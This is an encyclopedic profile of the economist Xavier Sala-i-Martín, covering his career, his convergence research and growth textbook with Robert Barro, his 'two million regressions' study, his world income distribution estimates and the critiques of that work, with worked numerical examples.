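# Xavier Sala-i-Martín: his career, research and public work

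## Education and academic career

Xavier Sala-i-Martín (born 1962 in Cabrera de Mar, Catalonia) is an economist at Columbia University in New York. He mainly studies economic growth, asking why some countries become rich, why others stay poor, and whether the poor ones catch up. Economists know him best for the research on convergence that he published with Robert Barro of Harvard in the early 1990s, and for their graduate textbook, *Economic Growth*. He later estimated the distribution of income among all the world's people, and he designed an index that the World Economic Forum used to rank countries by competitiveness. He is also well known in Catalonia from radio and television, and he is a former treasurer of FC Barcelona.

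### From Barcelona to Harvard

Sala-i-Martín attributes the start of his career to luck in *Somos el presente* (2004), his acceptance speech for a Spanish economics prize. He finished school at 17 with no idea what economics was, asked his parents which relative earned the most, and chose the degree that relative had taken. The education ministry assigned students to universities by place of residence, so he went to the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona, where several economists trained abroad had begun to teach. One of his teachers, Joaquim Silvestre, told him to do a doctorate in the United States. He worked on his English over a couple of summers as a water-ski instructor in Delaware.

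Sala-i-Martín received his economics degree in June 1985, held a Fulbright fellowship from 1985 to 1987, and received a master's degree from Harvard in June 1987 and a doctorate in May 1990. These dates come from his *Curriculum Vitae* (2022). His doctoral thesis was called "On Growth and States". Academic Tree, an online record of who supervised whom, lists Barro and N. Gregory Mankiw as his advisers.

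Sala-i-Martín went to Harvard to study mathematical microeconomics with Andreu Mas-Colell but changed his plans after about a year. In 1986 the Harvard economist Jeffrey Sachs hired him as an assistant in La Paz, where Sachs was advising Bolivia's planning minister. Hyperinflation, which Sala-i-Martín puts at 25,000 percent, had cut the incomes of people who were already very poor. He had never seen real poverty, and he came back convinced that economists had to do more than build elegant models. He switched to macroeconomics and international economics. He took no course in growth because, as he tells it, nobody worked on it any more.

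### Growth theory, old and new

Economists in this field usually measure average income by GDP per person, the value of what a country produces in a year divided by its population. Small differences in its growth rate add up over time. It doubles in about 70 years if it grows 1 percent a year, but in about 23 years if it grows 3 percent.

In *The Enduring Elixir of Economic Growth* (2006), an interview with the economist Brian Snowdon, Sala-i-Martín said that the most important question for an economist is "What is it that makes a country grow?" because growth affects human welfare more than anything else does. In the 2004 speech, he argued that for thousands of years the average person lived near subsistence everywhere, whether in the Egypt of the pharaohs, medieval Europe or Ming China, and social class separated the rich from the poor. Now a person's country matters more than their class.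 A taxi driver or a doctor in Japan lives far better than someone doing the same job in Zambia. Explaining why some people are poor therefore requires explaining why some countries are poor. This argument is about average incomes and doesn't address how income is distributed within a country, a question he took up later.

When he reached Harvard, the standard theory of economic growth was about thirty years old. Robert Solow and Trevor Swan had each published a version of this theory, called the neoclassical growth model, in 1956. Its central assumption is diminishing returns, meaning that each extra unit of capital (machines, buildings, roads) adds less output than the last. To see what this implies, suppose output per worker equals 10 times the square root of capital per worker. People save and invest a fifth of output, a tenth of the capital wears out each year, and population and technology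 stay fixed.

| Capital per worker | Output per worker | Investment | Wear | Growth of output over the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 20 | 10 | 4.9% |
| 200 | 141 | 28 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 300 | 173 | 35 | 30 | 0.8% |
| 400 | 200 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

The first extra 100 of capital adds 41 to output, the next adds 32 and the one after that 27. Wear rises in proportion to capital, but investment rises only in proportion to output, so the gap between them closes. When capital reaches 400, investment only replaces what wears out, and growth stops. Economists call this the steady state. If people doubled their saving to two-fifths of output, the economy would grow towards a higher steady state, with output of 400, and then stop again. In this model, saving more can raise the level of income, but only better technology can keep income growing, and the model takes the pace of technological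 progress as given. In the table, the poorer economy also grows faster than the richer one, a prediction that Sala-i-Martín would spend years testing.

Why leave technology, the one source of lasting growth, unexplained? Sala-i-Martín goes through the reason in *15 Years of New Growth Economics* (2002), a survey of the field. Technology is non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use it at once. If I eat a cookie, nobody else can eat it, but everyone can use Pythagoras's theorem at the same time. So a firm that wants to double its output can build a second plant just like the first, with twice the capital and twice the labour in total and the same blueprint in both. Output therefore has constant returns to scale in capital and labour alone: double those two and output doubles. For any such function, a result known as Euler's theorem gives

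$$F(K, L, A) = K\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial K} + L\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial L}$$

where $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $A$ is the level of technology. Under perfect competition, firms pay each input its marginal product, the extra output that one more unit of it brings. The right-hand side is then the firms' whole bill for capital and labour, and it uses up everything they produce. In the example above, out of an output of 100 per worker, 50 goes to the owners of capital and 50 to the worker. Nothing remains to pay for research, so if technology improves, the cause must lie outside the model.

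Paul Romer's "Increasing Returns and Long-Run Growth", published in 1986, reopened the subject. Romer got around the obstacle by treating knowledge as a by-product of investment. In his model, firms learn as they install new equipment, and no one has to pay for research. With enough of this learning, returns to capital need not diminish for the economy as a whole. In the simplest models of this kind, which economists call AK models, output is a fixed multiple of capital. If output equals capital in the example, every extra 100 of capital adds 100 of output. When people invest a fifth of output and a tenth of capital wears out each year, the economy grows by 10 percent a year for ever, whether it starts rich or poor. A higher saving rate now raises growth permanently, and a poor country has no built-in tendency to catch up. Economists call work that explains long-run growth from within the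 economy endogenous growth theory.

Theorists soon dropped the by-product assumption. In 1990 Romer assumed imperfect competition instead, so that a firm could charge more for a new product than it cost to make and recover its research spending. In 1992 Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt published a model in which firms improve existing products, and each improvement eliminates the profits of the firm that had the previous best version.

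Sala-i-Martín was not persuaded that the many market failures in such models justify subsidising research. If past inventions make new ones cheaper, firms ignore the benefit they pass on to later researchers and do too little research, so a subsidy helps. But if people make the easy inventions first, each one makes the next more expensive. Firms then do too much research, and the right policy is a tax. Theory alone does not show which case holds. The one distortion common to all the models is that the inventor's product costs too much, and the remedy is to subsidise buyers.

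Sala-i-Martín ends the survey with what he calls a confession of ignorance, admitting that economists still could not explain why Africa had grown so poorly since independence. Two years later, in the prize speech, he argued that no single theory of growth was true by itself. For example, Spain might need more innovation, while Zambia might first need primary schools, public health and secure property rights.

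### Yale and Columbia

Sala-i-Martín came to growth theory by teaching it. After Barro arrived at Harvard, he hired Sala-i-Martín as a teaching assistant. Sala-i-Martín had never studied the subject, so he wrote himself a set of notes. Olivier Blanchard asked to borrow them for his students at MIT. Copies spread, and in 1994 the notes became a book in Spanish, *Apuntes de Crecimiento Económico*. Sala-i-Martín says that writing down what was known in the field let him see the gaps, and he wrote papers to fill them. His main collaborator in this work was Barro, for whom he was a research assistant from 1987 to 1990.

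His first academic post after his doctorate was at Yale, where he became an assistant professor in 1990 and an associate professor in 1993. He moved to New York after a visit from Robert Mundell, the Columbia economist whose theory of common currencies underlies the euro. By Sala-i-Martín's account, Mundell told him, "A man who wears fuchsia jackets can only live in New York City," and he looked out of his office window at grass, trees and cows and accepted the offer.

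Sala-i-Martín has been a professor at Columbia since 1996 and has held the Grossman chair in development economics since 2008. Columbia University's *Xavier Sala-i-Martin* page lists him in that post and gives his fields as development economics and macroeconomics. For years he shared the first-year doctoral course in macroeconomics with Joseph Stiglitz, whom he described in 2004 as one of the cleverest people in the world and his intellectual opposite. He was a visiting professor at Harvard in 2003–04 and also held a visiting post at the Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. His CV dates the Barcelona post to the summers from 1994 to 2016, but his short biography at the journal World Economics gives 2005 as the end date.

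His doctoral students include Pietro Peretto and Gernot Doppelhofer. Peretto finished at Yale in 1994, according to RePEc, an online index of economics research. Doppelhofer finished at Columbia in 2000 and later wrote with Sala-i-Martín on the determinants of growth.

### Research on money, pensions and health

He did much of his work outside growth economics with Casey Mulligan. Their papers on money demand are about how much of their wealth people keep in cash and in accounts that pay little or no interest. One of these, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2000, is about the "extensive margin" at low interest rates, the choice of whether to hold any interest-bearing assets at all. If an investment account costs a household $30 a year in fees and trouble, putting $1,000 in it is not worthwhile at an interest rate of 2 percent, which earns $20, but is at 5 percent, which earns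 $50. The two also wrote about why public pensions exist and what political forces sustain them, a subject Sala-i-Martín had first addressed on his own in 1996 in "A Positive Theory of Social Security", which sets out to explain such schemes without judging them. He published papers with Nouriel Roubini in 1992 and 1995 on financial repression, the use of rules such as interest-rate ceilings to hold down the financial sector, often so that the government can borrow cheaply.

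Sala-i-Martín also studied how health programmes are evaluated. Agencies usually judge a programme against one disease, such as a measles vaccination campaign, by its effect on that disease. In *Longevity Complementarities under Competing Risks*, Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martín (1999) argued that this may greatly underestimate the benefit, because people face several causes of death at once. Suppose a child has a 50 percent chance of escaping disease A and, independently, a 50 percent chance of escaping disease B, so the chance of surviving both is 25 percent. Parents could raise the chance of escaping B to 60 percent by improving the child's nutrition. Without a vaccine against A, that effort would add 5 percentage points to overall survival. If a vaccine raised the chance of escaping A to 90 percent, the same effort would add 9 points, so parents would have more reason to make it. An evaluator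 who looked only at A would count the rise in overall survival from 25 to 45 percent and miss the further rise to 54 percent.

The paper won the Kenneth J. Arrow Award (in January 2000, according to Sala-i-Martín's CV). The award committee shortlists up to ten papers each year, and every member assesses each one for originality, method and clarity (International Health Economics Association [IHEA], 2023).

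### Prizes and teaching

His most prominent honour is the King Juan Carlos prize for economics. The CV describes it as a prize for the best economist in Spain and Latin America. The central bank's own notice, Banco de España's *Xavier Sala i Martín, galardonado con el Premio de Economía* (2004), is more sober: the Fundación José Celma Prieto set the prize up in 1986 to recognise the careers of Spanish and Latin American figures in economics, and a jury under the governor of the bank awards it every two years. Mas-Colell, the teacher he had gone to Harvard for, had won it in 1988 and sat on the 2004 jury. The jury's reasons put growth and development first, and single out the textbook with Barro. (The notice also has him born in 1963, a year later than the usual date.)

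Sala-i-Martín won a King Juan Carlos prize for researchers under 40 in the humanities and social sciences in 1998 and the Banco Herrero prize for Spanish economists under 40 in 2002. As of November 2022, his CV listed 91,443 citations on Google Scholar.

Yale's economics department named Sala-i-Martín its distinguished graduate teacher in 1992, and Yale College gave him a teaching prize in 1995. He won the equivalent graduate award at Columbia in 1998 and 1999, and the university's Lenfest Award for distinguished faculty in 2006. In April 2022, Columbia's graduate students voted him the best teacher of the first two years of the doctorate.

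## Research on convergence and the textbook Economic Growth

When Sala-i-Martín began his research, growth theorists disagreed about whether poor countries tend to catch up with rich ones. In the neoclassical growth model they do, because extra capital adds most to output where capital is scarce, but in the AK models of endogenous growth theory they do not. Economists could therefore test the theories by checking whether poorer economies had grown faster.

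### Three kinds of convergence

Barro and Sala-i-Martín distinguished several meanings of catching up. Beta-convergence is the tendency of poorer economies to grow faster than richer ones. Sigma-convergence is a fall over time in the spread of incomes across economies, which they measured by the standard deviation of the logarithm of income per person.

Conditional convergence is beta-convergence that appears only after allowing for differences such as saving, schooling and institutions. The neoclassical model predicts this weaker kind because each economy moves toward its own steady state. In the earlier example, a country that saves a fifth of its output moves toward an output of 200 per worker, and one that saves two-fifths moves toward 400. If the first now produces 150 per worker and the second 180, the first grows by about 1.7 percent over the next year and the second by 5.9 percent.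 The richer country grows faster, even though both have diminishing returns.

### The regression and the 2 percent rule

Barro and Sala-i-Martín (1991), in *Convergence across States and Regions*, derived an equation from the neoclassical model that they could estimate with data. In its simplest form it is

$$\frac{1}{T}\log\left(\frac{y_{i,t}}{y_{i,t-T}}\right) = a - \frac{1-e^{-\beta T}}{T}\,\log(y_{i,t-T}) + u_{i,t}$$

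Here $i$ stands for the state or region, $t$ for the final year and $T$ for the number of years observed. Income per person is $y_{i,t}$ at the end and $y_{i,t-T}$ at the start, so the left-hand side is the average growth rate. The constant $a$ reflects technological progress and the steady state, which this version assumes all the economies share. The error term $u_{i,t}$ covers everything else that affected growth, such as a war or a bad harvest. The equation is used to estimate $\beta$, the speed of convergence, which is positive if economies that started poorer grew faster and zero if starting income made no difference.

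The exponential comes from the model, in which the gap between an economy and its steady state, measured in logarithms, shrinks by a fraction $\beta$ each year. With $\beta$ at 2 percent, half of the gap closes in $\log 2/0.02$, or about 35 years. A region with half the average income and the same steady state as the rest starts with a logarithmic gap of −0.69. After 35 years the gap is −0.35, which corresponds to 71 percent of the average income. The region reaches 84 percent after 70 years and 92 percent after 105. It initially grows 1.4 percentage points a year faster than the average, and this advantage fades as the gap closes.

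Barro and Sala-i-Martín applied the same arithmetic to Germany, which had reunified a few months earlier. They assumed that incomes were twice as high in the west as in the east, and concluded that parity in the short run was "unimaginable".

Barro and Sala-i-Martín based their estimate of 2 percent convergence a year mainly on data from the United States. They had personal income per person, before government transfers, for 47 states and territories in 1880 and for all 48 contiguous states from 1900. The correlation between a state's income in 1880 and its growth over the next 108 years was −0.93. Estimates for single decades varied widely, and in the 1920s poorer states grew more slowly than richer ones, because farm prices collapsed and the farming states were already poor. When Barro and Sala-i-Martín allowed for each state's region and mix of industries, the estimates became much steadier,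 at about 2.2 percent a year overall.

Barro and Sala-i-Martín found a similar speed of convergence, about 1.8 percent a year, across 73 regions of seven Western European countries between 1950 and 1985. In Italy, four prosperous north-western regions went from 70 to 38 percent above the national average, while seven southern regions went from 32 to 25 percent below it. Barro and Sala-i-Martín argued that the south was still poor because it had started far behind, and that it was closing the gap at about the usual slow pace. Many people had taken its poverty as a sign that it would always lag.

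The slow pace of convergence was hard to explain. The speed of convergence depends on how quickly returns to capital diminish, which in turn depends on capital's share of income. In *Convergence*, Barro and Sala-i-Martín (1992) calculated that with a share of 35 percent, which is reasonable for machines and buildings, an economy should close half its gap in 5.5 years. To get close to the observed speed, they needed a share of about 80 percent, which they argued made sense if capital includes education and other investment in people.

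### From states to countries

The 1992 paper compares three samples, with and without extra variables that stand in for differences in the steady state. Without these variables, the regression shows no convergence among countries. The variables used for countries include school enrolment, government consumption and the number of revolutions and coups.

| Sample | Speed of convergence, starting income only | Speed with extra variables |
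|---|---|---|
| 98 countries, 1960–85 | −0.4% a year | 1.8% a year |
| 20 OECD countries, 1960–85 | 1.0% a year | 2.0% a year |
| 48 US states, 1963–86 | 2.2% a year | 2.4% a year |

Among the 98 countries, the richer ones grew slightly faster. The extra variables matter most for the countries and hardly at all for the states, as one would expect if only the states share a steady state. Barro and Sala-i-Martín calculated that if sub-Saharan Africa had been approaching the same path as the United States, its GDP per person would have grown by more than 6 percent a year instead of 0.8 percent.

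Some economists had taken poor countries' failure to catch up with rich ones as evidence for AK models. In his 2002 survey, Sala-i-Martín argued that they had tested the wrong prediction, and that conditional convergence was among the most robust findings in the data. He also accepted that the neoclassical model was not the only one consistent with this finding. More elaborate endogenous growth models also fit it, including some in which technology spreads slowly from rich countries to poor ones.

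This defends a theory of growth, but it offers little hope for a poor country whose steady state is low. In *The Classical Approach to Convergence Analysis*, Sala-i-Martín (1996) found conditional convergence across 110 countries while the spread of their incomes was growing. Lant Pritchett titled his paper on the subject "Divergence, Big Time". Sala-i-Martín conceded in the survey that conditional convergence is perhaps not the most interesting concept for anyone who wants to know whether the poor are gaining on the rich. He added that such comparisons give Lesotho as much weight as China, an objection that led him to study the incomes of people instead of countries.

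### Blanchard's and Quah's objections

Olivier Blanchard, who discussed the 1991 paper when it came out, accepted that incomes in US states had converged but doubted the paper's explanation. States trade with each other, and workers and capital move between them. If a state attracts capital and makes more of its product, the price of that product falls, so income per person can converge even without diminishing returns to capital. If wages rise in one state, workers move there until wages are level again. Barro and Sala-i-Martín had found that allowing for migration barely changed their estimates, which answers only part of Blanchard's objection. They also admitted that states' output and their residents' income converged at nearly the same speed, which was puzzling because output should converge faster when capital moves freely.

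Danny Quah of the London School of Economics made a different objection, based on Galton's fallacy. Very tall parents tend to have children closer to average height, but the spread of heights in the population need not shrink, because other children turn out unusually tall or short. Similarly, poor economies can grow faster on average while the spread of incomes stays the same or widens. Barro and Sala-i-Martín agreed, and replied that whether poor economies grow faster and whether the spread of incomes shrinks are different questions. For example, the spread of ranks in a sports league never changes, but one can still ask how quickly champions fall back to the middle.

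Their model shows how the two fit together. If $\sigma_t$ is the spread of log incomes in year $t$ and $\sigma_u$ is the size of the yearly shocks, then

$$\sigma_t^2 = e^{-2\beta}\sigma_{t-1}^2 + \sigma_u^2$$

Convergence narrows the existing spread, while new shocks widen it. For the US states, Barro and Sala-i-Martín estimated that these effects balance at a spread of about 0.18. The actual spread was 0.54 in 1880, when the South was still poor after the Civil War. It fell to 0.14 by 1976, then rose to 0.19 in 1988. If the states had started at 0.10 with the same $\beta$, the spread would have risen toward 0.18.

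Quah (1995), in *Empirics for Economic Growth and Convergence*, also asked why such different places all converge at 2 percent. He simulated economies whose incomes wandered at random, with no tendency to converge, and ran the usual regression on them. With 100 economies and 50 years of data, the average estimate was 2 percent, purely because of bias in small samples. With 50 economies it was 4 percent. But the simulated estimates varied much more than the published ones, so he concluded that the bias could explain only part of the pattern. He did find clear convergence among US states.

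Quah preferred to follow the whole distribution of incomes across countries, and saw it splitting into a rich group and a poor group with few countries between them. Sala-i-Martín replied in 2002 that this forecast was fragile. Later researchers had found that leaving out an oil producer that had once been relatively rich and then declined, such as Venezuela or Trinidad and Tobago, could reduce the predicted distribution from two peaks to one.

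### Convergence since 1990

The cross-country result of 1992 does not hold for recent decades. In 2021 Dev Patel, Justin Sandefur and Arvind Subramanian reported that poorer countries had been slowly catching up with richer ones since the mid-1990s, even without controlling for policies or schooling. In *Converging to Convergence*, also from 2021, Michael Kremer, Jack Willis and Yang You found a trend towards convergence from about 1990 and actual convergence from 2000.

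Kremer and his co-authors also examined why the simple and conditional results had moved closer together. Suppose a country with twice another's income scores one point higher for the quality of its institutions, and each point adds half a percentage point to growth. Institutions then give the richer country a half-point growth advantage, which offsets some of the poorer one's catch-up. The link between income and characteristics such as institutional quality had stayed much the same since 1990, but many of the policies and institutions had become much weaker predictors of growth, so the offset had shrunk. Investment, population growth and schooling predicted growth about as well as before.

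The period matters a great deal. In *It's too soon for optimism about convergence*, Johnson and Papageorgiou (2019) pointed out that the gap between the poorest and the richest countries had grown markedly over about 50 years. Jason Hickel and Dylan Sullivan of the Universitat Autònoma de Barcelona used data on 173 countries from 1960 to 2023 in "The Myth of Catch-up Development", published in *New Political Economy* in 2026. According to AlphaGalileo's *Global North-South income gap has widened dramatically*, a press release on the study, the absolute gap between advanced and developing economies grew by 170 to 270 percent. Developing countries' income as a share of advanced countries' income rose by at most 3 percentage points, entirely because of China.

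If a poor country grows by 4 percent a year and a rich one by 1.5 percent, the absolute income gap between them can grow for a long time while the relative gap shrinks.

| | Poor country | Rich country | Poor as share of rich | Absolute gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $1,000 | $40,000 | 2.5% | $39,000 |
| After 20 years | $2,191 | $53,874 | 4.1% | $51,683 |
| After 100 years | $50,505 | $177,282 | 28.5% | $126,777 |

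The absolute gap keeps widening for about 110 years, until the poor country reaches 38 percent of the rich one's income. The widening of 170 to 270 percent over 63 years is therefore weaker evidence against catch-up than it sounds. The gap would have widened by as much if both groups had grown at the same rate, anywhere from 1.6 to 2.1 percent a year, leaving their relative incomes unchanged. The small rise in the relative figure is stronger evidence against catch-up.

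Critics disputed that figure too. In the essay *Is capitalist core exploiting the periphery, or is it just Deep Roots?*, a blogger calculated that developing countries' income per person had risen from 11.5 percent of the rich countries' level in 1990 to 23.7 percent in 2023, or from 14.4 to 20.4 percent without China. Much of the disagreement probably comes from the starting year. Hickel and Sullivan describe deep slumps in Latin America, Africa, the Middle East and Eastern Europe during the 1980s and 1990s, so some of the rise since 1990 is recovery from those slumps.

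Another critic, in *addressing another hickel paper*, objected to comparing countries at market exchange rates, since a dollar buys more rice or housing in Ghana than in Germany. But Hickel and Sullivan used price-adjusted incomes as well as two kinds of market rates, so they give a range, as El Temps' *La bretxa entre nord i sud global es fa més ampla* (2026) explains.

The catch-up may also be ending. The blogger who criticised Hickel and Sullivan thinks so, and according to BasisPoint Insight's *Global Economic Convergence Is Stalling* (2026), it stopped in 2016 for the large emerging economies, though this is measured by the total size of their economies rather than income per person. Sub-Saharan Africa has also fallen further behind in education spending, one of the conditions for growth. According to *Human capital, unequal opportunities and productivity convergence* (2026), public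 spending on education per school-age person there fell from 6 percent of the European and North American level in 1980 to 3 percent in 2025.

### Two million regressions

Conditional convergence depends on which conditions a researcher controls for, and by the mid-1990s economists had proposed about 60 of them. Most were significant in some published regression, but many lost significance when the other variables in the regression changed. In a strict test in 1992, Ross Levine and David Renelt ran regressions with many combinations of variables and found that almost every variable was fragile, meaning that its effect changed sign or lost significance in at least one regression.

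Sala-i-Martín thought that no variable could reasonably pass such a test, since one odd regression among thousands was enough to fail it. In "I Just Ran Two Million Regressions", published in the *American Economic Review* in 1997, he looked at the whole range of estimates instead:

1. He collected 62 variables and kept three of them in every regression: income, life expectancy and primary school enrolment, all in 1960.
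2. He picked one of the other 59 to test, and added three more from the remaining 58. There are 30,856 ways to choose those three, and he ran a regression for each.
3. He averaged the 30,856 estimates of the tested variable's effect, giving more weight to regressions that fitted the data better.
4. He worked out how much of the resulting distribution lay on one side of zero. If it was at least 95 percent, he counted the variable as significantly related to growth. With a bell-shaped distribution, an average estimate about 1.65 standard errors from zero just passes.
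5. He repeated this for all 59 variables, which took 1,820,504 regressions.

Twenty-two of the 59 variables passed, including investment in equipment, the number of years a country had been open to trade, the rule of law, and the shares of the population belonging to several religions. Government spending and inflation did not.

In 2004, Kevin Hoover and Stephen Perez checked both tests on simulated data, in which they knew which variables mattered. Levine and Renelt's test missed most of those variables. Sala-i-Martín's identified most of them but also accepted many that had no effect, so some of the 22 are probably false positives.

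By then Sala-i-Martín had moved to a more systematic method. "Determinants of Long-Term Growth", which he published with Gernot Doppelhofer and Ronald Miller in 2004, covers 88 countries and 67 variables. They no longer kept three variables in every regression or fixed the number of variables. That allows $2^{67}$ possible regressions, roughly 150 billion billion, so their computer sampled them. They gave each regression $j$ a weight proportional to

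$$P(M_j)\; n^{-k_j/2}\; SSE_j^{-n/2}$$

where $P(M_j)$ is the probability they assigned to that regression before seeing the data, $n$ is the number of countries, $k_j$ is the number of variables in the regression, and $SSE_j$ is the sum of its squared errors. A better fit raises the weight and extra variables lower it. With 88 countries, an additional variable has to reduce the squared errors by about 5 percent to make up for the middle term alone.

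The authors assumed beforehand that about seven variables belong in the regression, which gives each of the 67 a starting probability of about 10 percent. They then calculated a new probability for each variable by adding up the weights of all the regressions that contained it. The probability rose for 18 variables. It reached about 80 percent for primary school enrolment, 77 percent for the price of investment goods and 69 percent for initial income. The highest probability, 82 percent, was for a variable that only marks whether a country is in East Asia, so the result does not explain why the region grew fast.

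The method is called Bayesian averaging of classical estimates. In 2010 Antonio Ciccone and Marek Jarociński applied it to successive revisions of the same international income statistics and found that modest revisions substantially changed the apparent importance of government, trade, population and geography. They concluded that the income figures were too imprecise for a method that starts with so few assumptions. Sala-i-Martín's two methods also cannot show what causes growth. If fast-growing countries buy more equipment because they are growing, investment in equipment will still appear important under both methods.

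### The textbook

The notes that Sala-i-Martín wrote as Barro's teaching assistant came out in December 1990 as two working papers, one on neoclassical models and one on endogenous growth. By 1991 he and Barro had a book manuscript called *Economic Growth*, which they cited in the convergence papers for their derivations. McGraw-Hill published the first edition in 1995, and MIT Press published the second, which has 654 pages, in 2004.

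The book starts with the Solow–Swan model, in which people save a fixed share of their income, and then moves to models in which households choose how much to save. It next covers models in which returns to capital do not diminish, followed by models in which firms invent new products or improve old ones. According to Sala-i-Martín's page on the book, later chapters deal with the spread of technology between countries, labour supply and population, and growth accounting, which divides growth into the parts due to capital, labour and everything else. The last chapters return to the convergence regressions, first for regions and then for a panel of countries from 1960 to 2000.

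Reviewing the first edition in 1996, The Economist called *Economic Growth* the first modern textbook on growth theory and praised its "admirable clarity (and much demanding maths)". In an endorsement for the publisher, Daron Acemoglu of MIT recommended it for a first graduate course. Undergraduates are more likely to encounter the research through the articles. Parker (2011) assigned the 1992 paper as the paper of the week in *Economics 314* at Reed College in Oregon and told students they could skip the details of one derivation.

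## Measuring world incomes and national competitiveness

After comparing countries in his convergence research, Sala-i-Martín began studying the incomes of individuals in the early 2000s. He wanted to know how many people were poor, and whether the gap between rich and poor was growing if everyone in the world counted equally. In the same years he designed an index of national competitiveness for the World Economic Forum, which holds the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos.

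### Building the world distribution of income

Nobody collects data on everyone's income, so economists estimate the world distribution of income from national accounts and household surveys. National accounts add up a country's production and spending from official records. Household surveys ask families what they earn or consume. In *The World Distribution of Income*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2006, Sala-i-Martín took each country's average income from the national accounts and used surveys to estimate how it was divided among the country's people. His estimates cover 138 countries, with 93 percent of the world's population, for every year from 1970 to 2000.

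In China in 1992, for example, the poorest fifth of the population received 6.2 percent of all income and the richest fifth 41.7 percent. If the average income was $2,000, the five fifths averaged about $620, $1,050, $1,580, $2,580 and $4,170. Sala-i-Martín turned such sets of five numbers into smooth curves by kernel estimation, which replaces each number with a small bell-shaped hump and adds the humps. He scaled each curve so that its average matched GDP per person and the area under it matched the population. He then added all the countries' curves to get one curve for the world. The world poverty rate is the share of the area under this curve that lies to the left of a poverty line.

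Most countries had surveys for only a few of the years. For the 81 countries with at least two surveys, Sala-i-Martín filled the gaps with a straight-line trend. Another 29 had one survey, so he used the average trend of their region. For the 28 with none, he used the region's income shares as well.

### Poverty and inequality from 1970 to 2000

Sala-i-Martín's October 2005 draft reports results for four poverty lines, all in 1996 dollars. The lowest is the World Bank's original "dollar a day".

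| Yearly income below | Poverty rate, 1970 | Poverty rate, 2000 | Poor people, 1970 | Poor people, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $495 | 15.4% | 5.7% | 534 million | 322 million |
| $570 | 20.2% | 7.0% | 700 million | 398 million |
| $730 | 29.6% | 10.6% | 1,029 million | 600 million |
| $1,140 | 46.6% | 21.1% | 1,617 million | 1,197 million |

At the $570 line, the number of poor people fell from 350 million to 41 million in East Asia and from 211 million to 33 million in South Asia. In sub-Saharan Africa it rose from 94 million to 297 million, and the region's share of the world's poor rose from 13 to 75 percent. The African figure for 2000 is probably too high. The Democratic Republic of Congo produced no national accounts during its civil war, so Sala-i-Martín estimated its average income at $230 by assuming that its earlier economic collapse had continued.

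These numbers are sensitive to the data and the exact poverty line. In *Parametric estimations of the world distribution of income*, he and Maxim Pinkovskiy, his former undergraduate student at Columbia, used a line of a dollar a day in 2000 prices and counted 967 million poor people in 1970 and 350 million in 2006. The decline is even steeper than in the figures above, but the starting figure is nearly twice as high.

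Inequality fell too, though much less. The Gini coefficient is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has all of it. The world's coefficient rose from 0.653 in 1970 to a peak of 0.662 in 1979, then fell to 0.637 in 2000. Seven other measures of inequality also fell after 1979, but one of them, the variance of log income, was still higher in 2000 than in 1970. Sala-i-Martín summed this up as "convergence, period!", a play on Pritchett's "Divergence, Big Time".

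One of the eight measures, the mean logarithmic deviation, is the exact sum of inequality between countries' average incomes and inequality within countries. The between-country part fell from 0.616 to 0.501, mainly because Asia grew fast. The within-country part rose from 0.246 to 0.319, offsetting more than half of that fall.

Without China, the world Gini rose from 0.620 to 0.648. Sala-i-Martín replied that anyone who leaves out the fifth of humanity that was catching up will naturally find that the rest diverged. When he left out China, Africa and the United States together, the Gini fell slightly, from 0.599 to 0.591. His reply is fair if the question is about inequality among people, but it means that the fall in inequality shows little about whether poor countries in general tend to catch up.

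### Milanovic on sparse surveys

Branko Milanovic, an economist at the World Bank, had already attacked the two 2002 working papers in which Sala-i-Martín first made such estimates. Milanovic (2002) called his critique *The Ricardian Vice*, after Joseph Schumpeter's name for piling up simplifying assumptions until the conclusion follows almost automatically. He calculated that surveys covered only about 16 percent of the combinations of country and year. Only the United States had a survey for every year.

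Five numbers per survey also give little information about the top of the distribution. The richest fifth of Americans received 48.9 percent of income in 1996. Given that share, the richest tenth could have received anywhere from 25 to 35 percent, which would put its average income anywhere from about $70,000 to $98,000.

Milanovic argued that some of the choices also biased the result towards falling inequality. The working papers left out the former Soviet Union, where inequality had soared; Russia's Gini had doubled from 0.24 to 0.48. He estimated that including the missing countries would add about 0.015 to the world Gini after 1990, enough to flatten the decline. The data also mixed surveys of households with surveys of individuals. Household surveys usually show more inequality, and they fell from 61 percent of the database for the 1970s to 10 percent for the 1990s, which could hide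 a real rise in inequality. Milanovic concluded that Sala-i-Martín had in effect measured population-weighted inequality between countries' averages and added a constant. Capéau and Decoster (2004), in *The Rise or Fall of World Inequality*, also concluded that he had calculated population-weighted inequality between countries.

The 2006 paper addressed part of this by adding the Soviet Union and most of its successor states, and by no longer assuming that everyone in a country without surveys had the same income. Inequality within countries was no longer constant in Sala-i-Martín's estimates but rose by 30 percent over the period, and world inequality still fell. He still relied on five numbers per survey and on straight lines through long gaps in the data. Milanovic himself later found a decline, though over a later period. In *Global Income Inequality in Numbers*, he suggested that inequality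 among the world's people fell between 1988 and 2008 for the first time since the Industrial Revolution.

### Ravallion on national accounts

Martin Ravallion, who worked on the World Bank's poverty estimates, objected to the use of GDP. In *By invitation* (2004), a column in The Economist, he pointed out that GDP includes investment and government spending as well as household consumption, so someone whose share of GDP is a dollar a day consumes less than that. Ravallion guessed that Sala-i-Martín should double his poverty line to make it comparable with the Bank's. At the doubled line of $1,140, there were 1.2 billion poor people in 2000, as the Bank had found. Much of the disagreement about the number of poor people was therefore about definitions. The poverty rate more than halved at the higher line too.

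The choice of average also affects the trend, because in many countries GDP has grown faster than the incomes people report. Suppose the average income in a survey is $1,000 and GDP per person is $1,500. Sala-i-Martín's method raises every reported income by half, so a person who reported $400 is counted as having $600, above the $495 poverty line. If the missing income belongs to the rich, that person is still poor. In *Measuring Poverty in a Growing World* (2005), Angus Deaton of Princeton found that richer households are less likely to take part in surveys, but also that national accounts overstate growth.

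### The dispute over African poverty

The same disagreement resumed in 2010, when Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martín published *African Poverty is Falling...Much Faster than You Think!* They reported that Africa's poverty rate had been falling rapidly since 1995. If the trend continued, the continent would meet the United Nations' first Millennium Development Goal of halving the 1990 poverty rate by 2015.

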